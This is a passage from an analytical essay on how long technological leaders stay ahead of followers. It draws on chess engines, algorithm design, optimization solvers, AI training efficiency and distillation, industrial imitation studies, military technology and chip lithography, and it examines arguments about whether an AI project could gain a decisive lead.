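We can convert that margin into a time lead using Stockfish's rate of progress. Its developers report gains of up to 46 points for Stockfish 18 over version 17 and up to 44 more for Stockfish 19. These releases span about two years, so 63 points is roughly a year and a half of Stockfish's recent progress. The conversion is crude because the developers' tests and the championship use different openings and time limits.

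Other measurements give a much smaller lead. On CCRL's fast-game list of May 2026, Stockfish 17.1 led Torch, Chess.com's private engine, by only 7 points, and twelve engines were within 50 points of Stockfish. Rybka 4.1 was 580 points behind, for an expected score of about 3%, although it ran on four processor cores and Stockfish on eight.

Stockfish has even lost first place in Fischer Random chess, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* (2025) listed Torch slightly ahead of it. A new version of Stockfish regained the lead by February, but *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) listed Reckless at 4101 and Stockfish 18 at 4093. These gaps are within the margins of error, and CCRL had not yet rated Stockfish 19.

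Reckless also shows how fast a follower can rise. According to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*, the engine's developer, Arseniy Surkov, first applied to enter TCEC in August 2024. Reckless finished 22nd in a TCEC side event in the spring of 2025 and 8th in the next edition that winter. A few months later, it came within one point of Stockfish in the top division, 34 to 35, but clearly lost the final.

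Stockfish has kept its lead even though its source code is public. Openness helps the developers because volunteers contribute ideas and computing time. The developers also learn from rivals. For version 19, they used a strong Leela network to re-evaluate hundreds of billions of training positions. A competitor can study all of Stockfish's methods, but a straight copy would not count as a new leader.

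The Stockfish project has a durable lead but not exclusive use of the capability, because anyone can download each new version for free on the day of its release. Engines whose makers kept the code to themselves, such as Rybka and Houdini, stayed on top for about three to five years at a time.

### "The Curve of Capability"

The 2010 essay *The Curve of Capability* used chess to argue that no single AI project would leap far ahead of the rest of the world. It started from the rule that each doubling of computing power increases capability by the same amount. In chess, each doubling seemed to add a roughly constant number of Elo points. In Go, extra computing power had done little to improve the strongest programs until new search methods arrived in the 2000s, after which progress followed the same pattern. If capability always grows this way, a small group would need enormous resources to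 pull away from everyone else.

Human evolution was one large exception that the essay had to explain. Human brains are only about three times the size of our ancestors' of five or six million years ago, yet humans gained language and came to dominate the planet. The essay argued that apes already had excellent perception and motor control and lacked only symbolic thought, so filling that single gap had a huge effect. It said AI had no such gap, because researchers were working on every promising approach. It added that other species could not copy the human brain, whereas engineers copy each other all the time.

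One critic replied that a better algorithm can help far more than many doublings of hardware, and gave factoring as an example. In 1977 the inventors of the RSA cipher published a 129-digit number that they thought would take quadrillions of years to factor. Researchers factored it in 1994, largely thanks to new methods.

Another critic objected that the essay had collected similar-looking examples without explaining why the rule should hold. The author admitted having no rigorous model but suggested two reasons. The first was that finding a solution is often exponentially harder than checking one. The second was that if a task makes up 10% of a job, even a perfect method for that task shortens the whole job by at most 10%, so a breakthrough in one area has a limited effect overall.

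Chess measurements support the rule only over a limited range, since the Elo gain from a doubling shrinks as search gets deeper. Even if the rule held exactly, it would not prevent a large lead. At 50 points per doubling, a project with a thousand times its rival's computing power would be about 500 points ahead and score 95% against it. The essay's conclusion therefore depends much more on its claim that engineers copy each other, which the history of chess supports. Neither Rybka's secrecy nor AlphaZero's new method kept rivals from catching up for more than a few years.

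Felten used the chess trend to make a related argument about AI systems that design better AI systems. If designing them is like playing chess, exponentially greater intelligence brings only steady improvements in design. If the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of current intelligence, then intelligence after time T grows roughly as T × log T, barely faster than a straight line. Felten found such diminishing returns plausible but said nobody could be sure.

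Go later became a harder case for the essay. In January 2015 Grace described the best Go programs as close to human level but not above it. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one. A single company had moved well ahead of other Go programmers by using a new method and a lot of computing power. Its lead was also temporary, since DeepMind published its methods and other groups built their own superhuman Go programs within about two years.

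## Algorithm design: provable limits, long plateaus and shared methods

Nobody knows how far today's chess engines are from perfect play. For a few other problems, though, mathematicians have proved that every possible algorithm, or step-by-step method, needs at least a certain number of steps. This minimum also limits how far ahead anyone can be.

### Sorting, where the ceiling has a proof

Suppose a program sorts a list of names by comparing two at a time. Three names have six possible orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons can distinguish at most four orders, and the program will sometimes need a third. In general, n names have n! orders (n × (n − 1) × ... × 1), and k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k of them. In the worst case, any method therefore needs at least

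log2(n!) ≈ n × log2(n) − 1.44n

comparisons, which is about 18.5 million for a million names. Comparing every name with every other takes half a trillion. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, sorts each half of the list separately and then merges the halves. It needs at most 18.95 million comparisons, only 2.5% above the minimum. No company or secret agency can have a method that beats it by more than that in the worst case.

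The proof applies only to methods that compare items. If the items are whole numbers from a small range, a program can count how often each number occurs and then write out the sorted list. Sherry and Thompson (2021), who traced the history of 113 families of algorithms in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, put this at about 4n steps for n items, or four million steps for a million items. They treat sorting without comparisons as a separate family. So a limit on one method may not apply to other methods of doing the same task, as with propellers and jets.

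### Matrix multiplication, where nobody knows the ceiling

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying matrices makes up most of the computation in a neural network. For two matrices with N rows and N columns, the method taught in schools takes N³ multiplications, so doubling N multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. If a program applies this method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix, doubling N multiplies the work by only seven, which lowers the exponent of N from 3 to log2(7), or about 2.807.

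Nobody improved on Strassen's exponent for nine years. Between 1978 and 1990 researchers lowered it to 2.376, then made no progress for twenty years. By 2024 the exponent was 2.3713. The true limit could be anywhere between 2 and 2.3713, so the records may still be far from it even though a chart of them looks like the end of an S-curve. The limit can't be lower than 2, because writing down the answer takes N² steps. In 2015 Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that the approach behind the records of that time could never get below 2.3725. Other researchers have since got below that figure by changing the approach.

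A lower exponent may bring no practical gain, because the number of steps also depends on a constant multiplier. Suppose that, for matrices with N rows, Strassen's method takes N^2.807 steps and a newer one takes a million times N^2.371. The newer method is faster only if N^0.436 is more than a million, which requires matrices with about 60 trillion rows, too large for any computer to store. Sherry and Thompson knew of no working program that used the 1990 algorithm or its successors. Even if the constants were equal, all the progress since 1990 would save only about 6% of the work for matrices with a million rows.

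Matrix multiplication is unusual in this respect. Sherry and Thompson could reconstruct the number of steps, including constants, for 65% of their algorithm families, and the gains were almost the same with the constants as without them.

An algorithm with a strong theoretical guarantee can also perform poorly in practice. Linear programming finds the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of constraints, such as a factory's limited supplies. The ellipsoid method's running time provably grows only as a power of the problem's size. But no version of it has performed well in practice, according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023). New versions of the simplex method, which have no such guarantee, have done far better.

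### How fast algorithms have improved

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace concluded that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. Improvements were mostly incremental, so progress looked fairly smooth. Her examples included chess, Go, factoring, satisfiability and optimization.

The largest number anyone had factored grew steadily from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 digits, or roughly 5.5 digits a year. The computing work behind each record also rose about ten-thousand-fold after 1990, so Grace could not determine how much of the progress came from better methods.

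Solving a satisfiability (SAT) problem means finding out whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, for example. Grace analyzed results from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 SAT competitions. For 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive competitions, the best solving time fell by an average of 19% a year. It fell by 24% a year for problems that had taken more than 100 seconds, and by 9% for those that had taken less than one second.

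Progress on individual problems varied widely around these averages. In a separate collection of records, one problem took more than 3,000 seconds in 1994 and a fifth of a second in 1996. None of the solvers listed between 1994 and 2008 solved another problem, c6288. The researcher who assembled these records wanted to illustrate rapid progress, so Grace gave more weight to the competitions, which had chosen their problems in advance.

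Progress was fastest in mixed-integer programming (MIP), a form of optimization in which some answers must be whole numbers, such as the number of pilots an airline assigns to a flight. Some MIP software roughly doubled in speed every year on fixed hardware. Again, this field drew attention because it was improving quickly. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a well-known 21-year comparison was designed by the chief executive of Gurobi, which sells MIP software, and that he had a reason to show large gains.

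Sherry and Thompson's survey reduces this selection problem because it includes every algorithm family treated as important in 57 textbooks. About half of the families had hardly improved since their first algorithm, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year on average, usually because a new method made an impossibly slow task feasible. The amount of improvement also depended heavily on the size of the problem.

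| Size of the problem | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Improvements were large but rare, averaging 1.44 per family after the first algorithm. One problem is to find which run of adjacent numbers in a list has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982 three improvements had reduced this to about n steps, a trillionth as many when n is a million. The exponent can't be lowered further, because any method must read all n numbers.

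Progress looks smoother in Grace's account partly because it averages over many problems. If one problem in a hundred suddenly becomes easy each month, the average improves steadily. But a firm that depends on one particular problem may see no progress for twenty years and then a sudden jump. Whoever discovered the improvement could gain an enormous lead by keeping it secret.

Progress in the textbook families has also slowed since the 1970s, when researchers improved 34% of the families then known. Sherry and Thompson could not tell whether progress had hit a real ceiling because many algorithms had reached their limits, or had slowed without one because the easy ideas had run out or researchers had turned to approximate methods, which the survey excludes.

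### Who kept the advantage

The textbook algorithms gave nobody a lasting lead, since anyone could read how they worked. Stack Overflow's *Forget Moore's Law. Algorithms drive technology forward* (2021) calls such published methods an "algorithmic commons". Access to practical software varies more.

SAT solving is one of the more open areas of algorithm design. The SAT competition publishes its problems and detailed results, and entrants in its main tracks have to release their source code, so rivals can study a winner's methods before the next contest. Teams often build on each other's programs. Kissat won the main track in 2020, and the next year's winner, Kissat_MAB, was another team's modification of it.

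In mixed-integer programming, companies sell the best solvers and keep their code secret. Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University, has compared solvers for decades. The table comes from Mittelmann (2019), *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, a talk he updated in March 2026. Each solver had up to two hours per problem on a set of 240. The times are averages relative to the fastest solver in that year's test.

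| Solver | Access | Time in 2023 | Solved in 2023 | Time in latest test | Solved in latest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | Commercial | 1 | 227 | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| COPT | Commercial | 1.54 | 212 | 1 | 219 |
| OptVerse | Commercial | Not in test | Not in test | 1.72 | 210 |
| HiGHS | Open source | 8.83 | 159 | 7.36 | 162 |
| SCIP | Open source | 10.9 | 137 | 9.93 | 136 |

The open solvers did not catch up with COPT in these years. HiGHS took 5.7 times as long as COPT in 2023 and 7.4 times as long in the latest test, although the computers and program versions had changed. *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* reports a ratio of 6.6 in another set of results, from November 2025. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) notes that HiGHS has since improved its use of parallel processors.

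The number of years this 7.4-fold lead represents depends on how fast the software improves. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared solvers from the start and end of that period. Better algorithms made mixed-integer solvers about 50 times faster, and hardware added another factor of 20. For ordinary linear programs, the gain from algorithms was only about ninefold. A factor of 50 over two decades is a little over 20% a year, and at that rate a 7.4-fold lead equals about ten years of progress. At the yearly doubling that Grace reported for an earlier period, it would equal about three. Koch and colleagues thought their figures considerably underestimated the progress, because modern programs solve in seconds many problems that the old ones could not solve at all.

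The commercial lead may also be larger than the table shows, because three of the best-known products are missing: Gurobi, IBM's CPLEX and FICO's Xpress. In 2018 Gurobi advertised a large advantage over the other two, based on a selection of 99 of the 240 problems. Gurobi apologized, but IBM and FICO had their results removed from Mittelmann's comparisons. Gurobi withdrew in August 2024, as Mittelmann explains in *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*.

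Some of the measured lead may come from tuning a program to the test. The 240 problems have been public since 2018, and *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX Benchmarking Performance Analysis* (2023), a paper about a rival vendor's product, describes tuning to them as common among commercial teams. Mittelmann shuffles the rows and columns of each problem to make this harder. In late 2025, Huawei's OptVerse was slightly faster than COPT, but after he changed the shuffle and reran the test, OptVerse took 1.72 times as long as COPT. That suggests tuning to the earlier shuffle, though changes to the programs could also have contributed. COPT's advantage over HiGHS looks more solid, because in Mittelmann's separate linear programming tests it was nearly the same with or without problems he had kept secret.

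The leading commercial companies have changed over time, and secret code did not stop well-funded newcomers from catching up quickly. CPLEX was an early leader, but Gurobi, whose founders had worked on CPLEX, presented its first results in 2008 and overtook CPLEX in the following decade. The Chinese company Cardinal Operations launched COPT in 2019, and four years later COPT took only 1.54 times as long as Gurobi.

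The open projects have had more trouble. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* describes solver development as slow, expensive and risky work requiring mathematicians and skilled software engineers. Companies can also use whatever academics publish without giving anything back, much as the NSA did in cryptography. In *Parallelizing the dual revised simplex method* (2015), for example, researchers described a way to speed up linear programming, and one of them then built it into Xpress.

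Which solver leads also depends on the type of problem. On one class of nonlinear problems, the open-source program SHOT was about 2.5 times as fast as COPT, although SHOT relies on a separate mixed-integer solver for part of the work. On another nonlinear class, always picking the fastest solver for each problem would take only 18% as long as using the best single program.

### How quickly AI training becomes more efficient

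Researchers usually express algorithmic progress in AI as the yearly fall in the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed fell almost threefold a year. Other estimates are about sixfold a year, and 16- to 60-fold for catch-up progress, meaning progress in matching a level some model has already reached.

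The differences greatly affect how soon a follower can reach the leader's present level. Suppose the follower has one hundredth of the leader's compute, its budget stays fixed, and it gets every improvement immediately. If the compute needed for that level falls by a factor of g each year, the follower reaches it after ln(100)/ln(g) years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for the follower to reach the leader's present level |
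|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The full range of estimates is even wider, from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, according to a newsletter article from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Its author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, though he implies that his answer could change from day to day.

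One cause of the disagreement is missing data. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy for new models within a few years. Some researchers choose a score and draw a line through the models that reached it with less and less compute. With only a handful of models, this method has produced absurd figures, such as 30,000-fold a year. Others fit a statistical model to many systems at once, which requires assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed that every developer had equally good algorithms on a given date. Parker Whitfill argued that this could have inflated their estimate of the growth rate as much as ninefold.

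The estimates also differ in which kinds of progress they include. Most leave out much of the training that teaches a finished language model to reason. Catch-up figures can be high partly because a later developer can train on an existing model's answers, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so it cannot move ahead this way.

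### Gains that appear only at large scale

The same published improvement can be worth much more to a developer with more compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models without recent innovations and measured how much more compute the models needed to reach the same performance. Most innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the innovations they tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 they got by multiplying the separate savings. Even with generous allowances for untested innovations, the total was less than 100, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated about 22,000 over roughly a decade.

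To explain the difference, Gundlach and colleagues compared two network designs at several scales. The LSTM was a leading design for language before 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The transformer's advantage grew with scale: the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one.

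They then extended these trends to the compute used for large models in 2023 and obtained a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better way to divide compute between model size and the amount of training text.

In their extrapolation, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 63% a year if compute grows 4.1-fold a year, or about 2.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would therefore get only about a fifth of the leader's efficiency gain from switching to the transformer. Publishing the transformer helped everyone but increased the largest developers' advantage.

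*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the idea with an extreme case. Let A be the quality of the available algorithms, T the training compute and C the resulting capability. The usual assumption is

C = A × T

If gains depend completely on scale, the formula becomes

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose both developers have algorithms of quality 100, but the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10. Under the first formula, the leader is ten times as capable as the follower. Under the second, it is a hundred times as capable, and raising algorithm quality to 1,000 would help neither developer until they had more compute.

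Scale may also help the leader discover improvements. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a change with large benefits at scale can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small experiment. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms?* suggests a similar explanation for progress in algorithms generally, that good ideas may always be plentiful but researchers need better hardware to test them.

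The evidence for scale dependence is suggestive but limited. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while large language models have hundreds of billions. Epoch AI's author called it heroic to extrapolate across five orders of magnitude of compute. The estimate also depends on how well the researchers tuned the LSTM, and they did not test better data or any innovation after 2023. Ho and colleagues had used data on published models to look for changes in how performance improves with scale, and found the effect negligible. But compute and algorithms improved together in those years, so their effects are hard to separate in such data.

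Even if the pattern is real, it may reflect what developers chose to work on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers produced algorithms suited to large scale because they were scaling up. If so, a developer short of compute might find improvements that work well at smaller scale.

Scale also does not explain recent progress very well. An Epoch AI writer notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for their models. Unlike the transformer's design, this data is mostly private.

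## How followers catch up, and what slows them

A company that keeps its data or code private makes copying harder, but its rivals have other ways to reach the same capability. They can read what the company publishes, hire its staff, take its product apart or steal its secrets. They can also work out the methods for themselves, or wait until the equipment they need becomes cheap.

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked executives in 130 American lines of business to rate various ways of learning about a rival's new technology, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective).

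| Way of learning | New products | New production processes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Reverse engineering | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Licensing | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Hiring the innovator's researchers | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Publications and technical meetings | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Patent documents | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Conversations with the innovator's employees | 3.6 | 3.6 |

These are opinions about typical cases, and the averages are close together, but executives gave the highest score to a firm's own research. One explained that the effort of finding out what a competitor has done can also help a firm's other projects.

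### The channels one by one

Published research is available to every rival at once and costs them almost nothing to read, but it contains only what the author chose to write down. It can even help other countries more than the author's own. In 1962 the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published a theory of how the edges of an object scatter radio waves. Engineers at the American company Lockheed used it in the 1970s to design the first stealth aircraft, which radar can hardly detect.

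People who change employers take unwritten knowledge with them. How much this matters varies a lot between industries. Hiring a rival's researchers scored 5.1 as a way to learn about new processes in one group of 43 industries and 2.4 in another group of 19. Software is probably closer to the first group. For example, Gurobi's founders had worked on CPLEX, and Anthropic's came from OpenAI.

Reverse engineering works better for products than for processes, because a rival can buy the product but not the factory. Reverse engineering exposed the secrets of the chess engine Rybka. Customers of a commercial AI model usually can't take it apart, since it runs on the developer's computers and they see only its answers.

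Espionage can deliver a complete design, but the thief still has to build it. Kokotajlo points out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs, and still needed four more years to make its own. A stolen AI model would be useful sooner, because its trained parameters work as soon as the thief loads them on suitable chips. However, they do not reveal how to train the next model.

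Independent discovery is common because researchers who face the same problem and know the same literature often find the same answer. Academic cryptographers, for example, independently found the public-key methods that GCHQ had already discovered. The more rivals there are, the sooner one succeeds. If each has a 20% chance per year of finding a secret idea, a single rival takes five years on average. With ten independent rivals, the chance that at least one finds it within a year is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Executives in the survey by Levin and colleagues typically thought three to five firms could duplicate a major innovation. With four rivals, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 59%.

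Falling input prices help even a follower that learns nothing from the leader. In the earlier example, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's compute reached the leader's present level after 4.2 years if the compute needed fell threefold a year. If a dollar also buys 30% more compute each year (roughly Epoch AI's estimate), the cost falls 3.9-fold a year and the wait shrinks to about 3.4 years, though the leader will have advanced further by then.

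### How fast secrets leak and how long copying takes

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Detailed knowledge of how it worked generally reached them within about a year.

Competitors that know how a product works still need time and money to bring their own version to market. In 1981 Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published a study of 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovators estimated the cost and time of imitation for the other 14. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation on average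 and took about 70% as long, from the start of applied research to the first sale.

Imitation costs varied widely around these averages. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. For one product in seven, it cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience in a specialized field. Patents do not disclose that kind of know-how, and they often did not prevent imitation. Competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

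Together, the two studies suggest that when a follower starts matters more than how much time it saves by copying. Suppose a product takes five years to develop. A rival that learns the details a year after launch, and then needs 70% as long, will launch its own version four and a half years after the innovator. A rival that starts as soon as it hears of the decision to develop the product will be only 12 to 18 months behind, even if it saves no time by copying. So learning early that the leader has committed to a certain approach may help a follower more than having a finished product to study.

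Levin and colleagues found similar durations in their survey. In 89 of 129 lines of business, the typical respondent said rivals need one to three years to duplicate a major new unpatented product. For an ordinary unpatented product, the most common answer was six months to a year.

All these figures describe legal imitation in American industry, mostly manufacturing, decades ago. They also concern products that already existed, where followers have their advantage. Mansfield's *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* found that Japanese firms tended to develop new products and processes more quickly and cheaply than American ones, but apparently only when they built on technology from outside the firm rather than from their own laboratories.

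### Distillation

Distillation lets AI developers copy a product without seeing inside it. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and collects the answers. It discards the bad answers and trains its own model, the student, to predict the rest word by word. The student learns from complete solutions, so it need not discover them by trial and error.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek measured the benefit in its January 2025 paper on R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained several smaller models on them. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics contest for school pupils, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same starting model solved 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it by trial and error instead.

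The student therefore came close to its teacher but did not overtake it. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the frontier might still require stronger starting models and more training by trial and error.

DeepSeek owned the teacher model in that experiment, but developers also accuse each other of distilling models without permission. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

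These accusations come from competitors, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the student models improved. If Anthropic's account is right, though, the delay before copying can begin has shrunk from Mansfield's year to a day. A developer can prevent this kind of copying by using its best model only internally, but then that model earns nothing from customers.

### Public ideas, private ideas and the flaw in Kokotajlo's argument

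Kokotajlo models the same choice between sharing and hoarding among competing projects. Each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. Everybody can use a published idea, but only the project that discovered a hoarded idea can use it until somebody else finds it independently.

In the 2019 version, the leading project produces private ideas slightly faster than the runner-up, and both can use all public ideas. The leader's advantage therefore grows, even though the rest of the world together discovers far more. Kokotajlo concluded that a project could get years ahead without producing more innovations than everyone else combined.

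His later version adds that a project makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. If every project hoards all its ideas, the lead in ideas keeps growing but the lead in time stays the same, as is usual with exponential growth.

The result changes if most ideas are public. In an example with invented numbers, the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from the public pool, and AI then makes all research ten times faster.

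| | Before the speed-up | One year after the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| New public ideas per year | 900 | 9,000 |
| Leader's new private ideas per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Follower's new private ideas per year | 80 | 800 |
| Leader's advantage in ideas | 980 | 1,180 |
| Time the follower needs to gain that many ideas | 12 months | 1.4 months |

The leader's advantage has grown by 200 ideas, but its lead in time has fallen by almost nine-tenths. To be 12 months ahead again, it would need an advantage of 9,800 ideas, which would take 44 years if its advantage grew by 200 a year.

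In 2019, Kokotajlo assumed that a project could keep its lead in time while progress sped up, but he overlooked how hard this is when the leader produces only a small part of the world's ideas. As he later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold speed-up is then nearly as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one at the old speed.

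One reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. In that case the leader in the example would be slightly better off after the speed-up, but would have only weeks to use its advantage. Kokotajlo replied that this might be true and called his model "a bit janky".

A more promising defence of the original argument is that leaks may not speed up along with research. In the table, public ideas reach everyone immediately, but secrets leak only as fast as people talk, change jobs and spy. A follower that depends entirely on leaks that take a year will stay a year behind. If research becomes ten times faster and leaks do not, that year will contain ten times as many ideas.

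Kokotajlo made a similar point in 2019. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise, but he thought a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project. In the review, he still expected slow leaks to help the leader but was not sure they would outweigh the effect of shared progress. The outcome depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from people and how much comes from sources that speed up, such as open research and distillation.

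### Why a blueprint is often not enough

The products in Mansfield's sample that were most expensive to imitate seem to have depended on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through experience and cannot fully write down. For example, an engineer may see at once that one design will be easier to manufacture than another without being able to explain why.

Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that tacit knowledge has made advanced weapons much harder to copy than they were a century ago. An imitator has an advantage over the innovator only if it can acquire the necessary laboratories, factories and skills fairly easily and the innovator's know-how spreads quickly.

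Both conditions held before the First World War, when an industrial country's main obstacle to building modern battleships was money. Germany soon matched HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906 that made older ones obsolete. Japan bought British warships, studied them, and by 1913 had commissioned two battleships that were larger and faster than their British counterparts.

Combat aircraft have become far more complex, going from hundreds of components in the 1930s to about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any two components could potentially interfere with each other, and n components form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. That is about 45,000 pairs for 300 components and 45 billion for 300,000. Most of these pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. The tolerances are also tiny. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible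 to radar.

A spy who obtains the design gets little of this. The Walker spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. Even a friendly, wealthy imitator can struggle. Japan developed its F-2 fighter from the American F-16C after decades of cooperation with the United States, but the F-2 was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much.

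Gilli and Gilli's main modern case is China's attempt to match the F-22, an American stealth fighter. China's J-20 entered service in 2017, about twelve years after the F-22, despite extensive cyber espionage. Engines were a particular weakness. *Buy, Build, or Steal*, a 2011 study, found that the two most modern fighters China was then producing still relied on imported Russian engines.

Not every military technology fits this account. Trimble, in *The Weekly Debrief*, notes that China has deployed an air-to-air missile with a longer range than the most advanced one from the American company Raytheon, and fielded a manoeuvring hypersonic weapon before the United States did. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) repeats another objection, from the political scientist Robert Farley, that although China trails the United States in stealth, it is ahead of every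 other country. Judging a follower only by whether it has caught up with the leader can therefore miss very rapid progress.

An imitator may also misunderstand what it is copying. Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026) describes a US Air Force analysis which found that China attributes American success with stealth mainly to advanced technology. The Air Force instead credits the way American forces combine stealth with the rest of their air operations. It is not a neutral judge, but a rival that copied only the aircraft would miss any advantage that comes from this combination.

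Training a large AI model probably also depends on tacit knowledge, such as which data to mix or how to rescue a failing run. But anyone who has the finished model's file can copy it perfectly without that knowledge, which nobody can do with a jet engine. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore applies better to AI research teams and the chips they use than to finished models.

### Lithography, capital and export controls

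The most advanced chips require machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. A laser hits tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, turning each into a plasma that emits the light, and a series of extremely smooth mirrors directs it onto the silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it relies on a long chain of specialized suppliers, such as the German company Zeiss for the mirrors. Besides matching ASML's own skills, a follower would have to match those of its suppliers or persuade them to sell to it.

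Reuters reported in December 2025 that ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001, and that the first commercial chips from its machines appeared in 2019. It also reported that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in early 2025. The Chinese prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

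If the 2030 date proves correct, China will have been 24 years behind at the prototype stage and 11 years behind at the stage of working chips. It will have gone from prototype to working chips in five years, compared with eighteen for ASML. Copying would have saved far more time than in Mansfield's average case, but the lead would still have lasted more than a decade. However, the two prototypes may not be comparable, and projects of this kind often miss their targets.

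ASML's position depends on more than money. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese companies that once dominated chip lithography, had plenty of experience but never brought an EUV machine to market. Capital is a barrier mainly because the investment takes a long time to pay off and may fail completely. A government that wants independence from foreign suppliers can accept that risk more easily than a company can.

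Export controls deprive a follower of equipment, but they also create demand for a domestic substitute, and they can be evaded. Since 2019 the Dutch government has prevented ASML from shipping EUV machines to China, which gives China a reason to develop its own. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union accurate milling machines, which helped it make better submarine propellers. The public learned of the sale only in 1987.

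Suppose a control on chips leaves an AI developer with a quarter of the compute it would otherwise have, and the compute needed for any given capability falls by two-thirds each year. The developer then reaches each level of capability ln(4)/ln(3) years later, or about 15 months. The delay is shorter if its supply of chips grows in the meantime. If the control also blocks the machines for making better chips, the developer's compute may fall to a tenth of what it would otherwise have, which would raise the delay to about 25 months.

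### How often anyone leads by three years

While preparing a follow-up to his 2019 argument, Kokotajlo asked on an online forum how often a technology project is three or more years ahead of its nearest competitor. He wanted examples from fields where others were seriously trying to compete, and preferably statistics.

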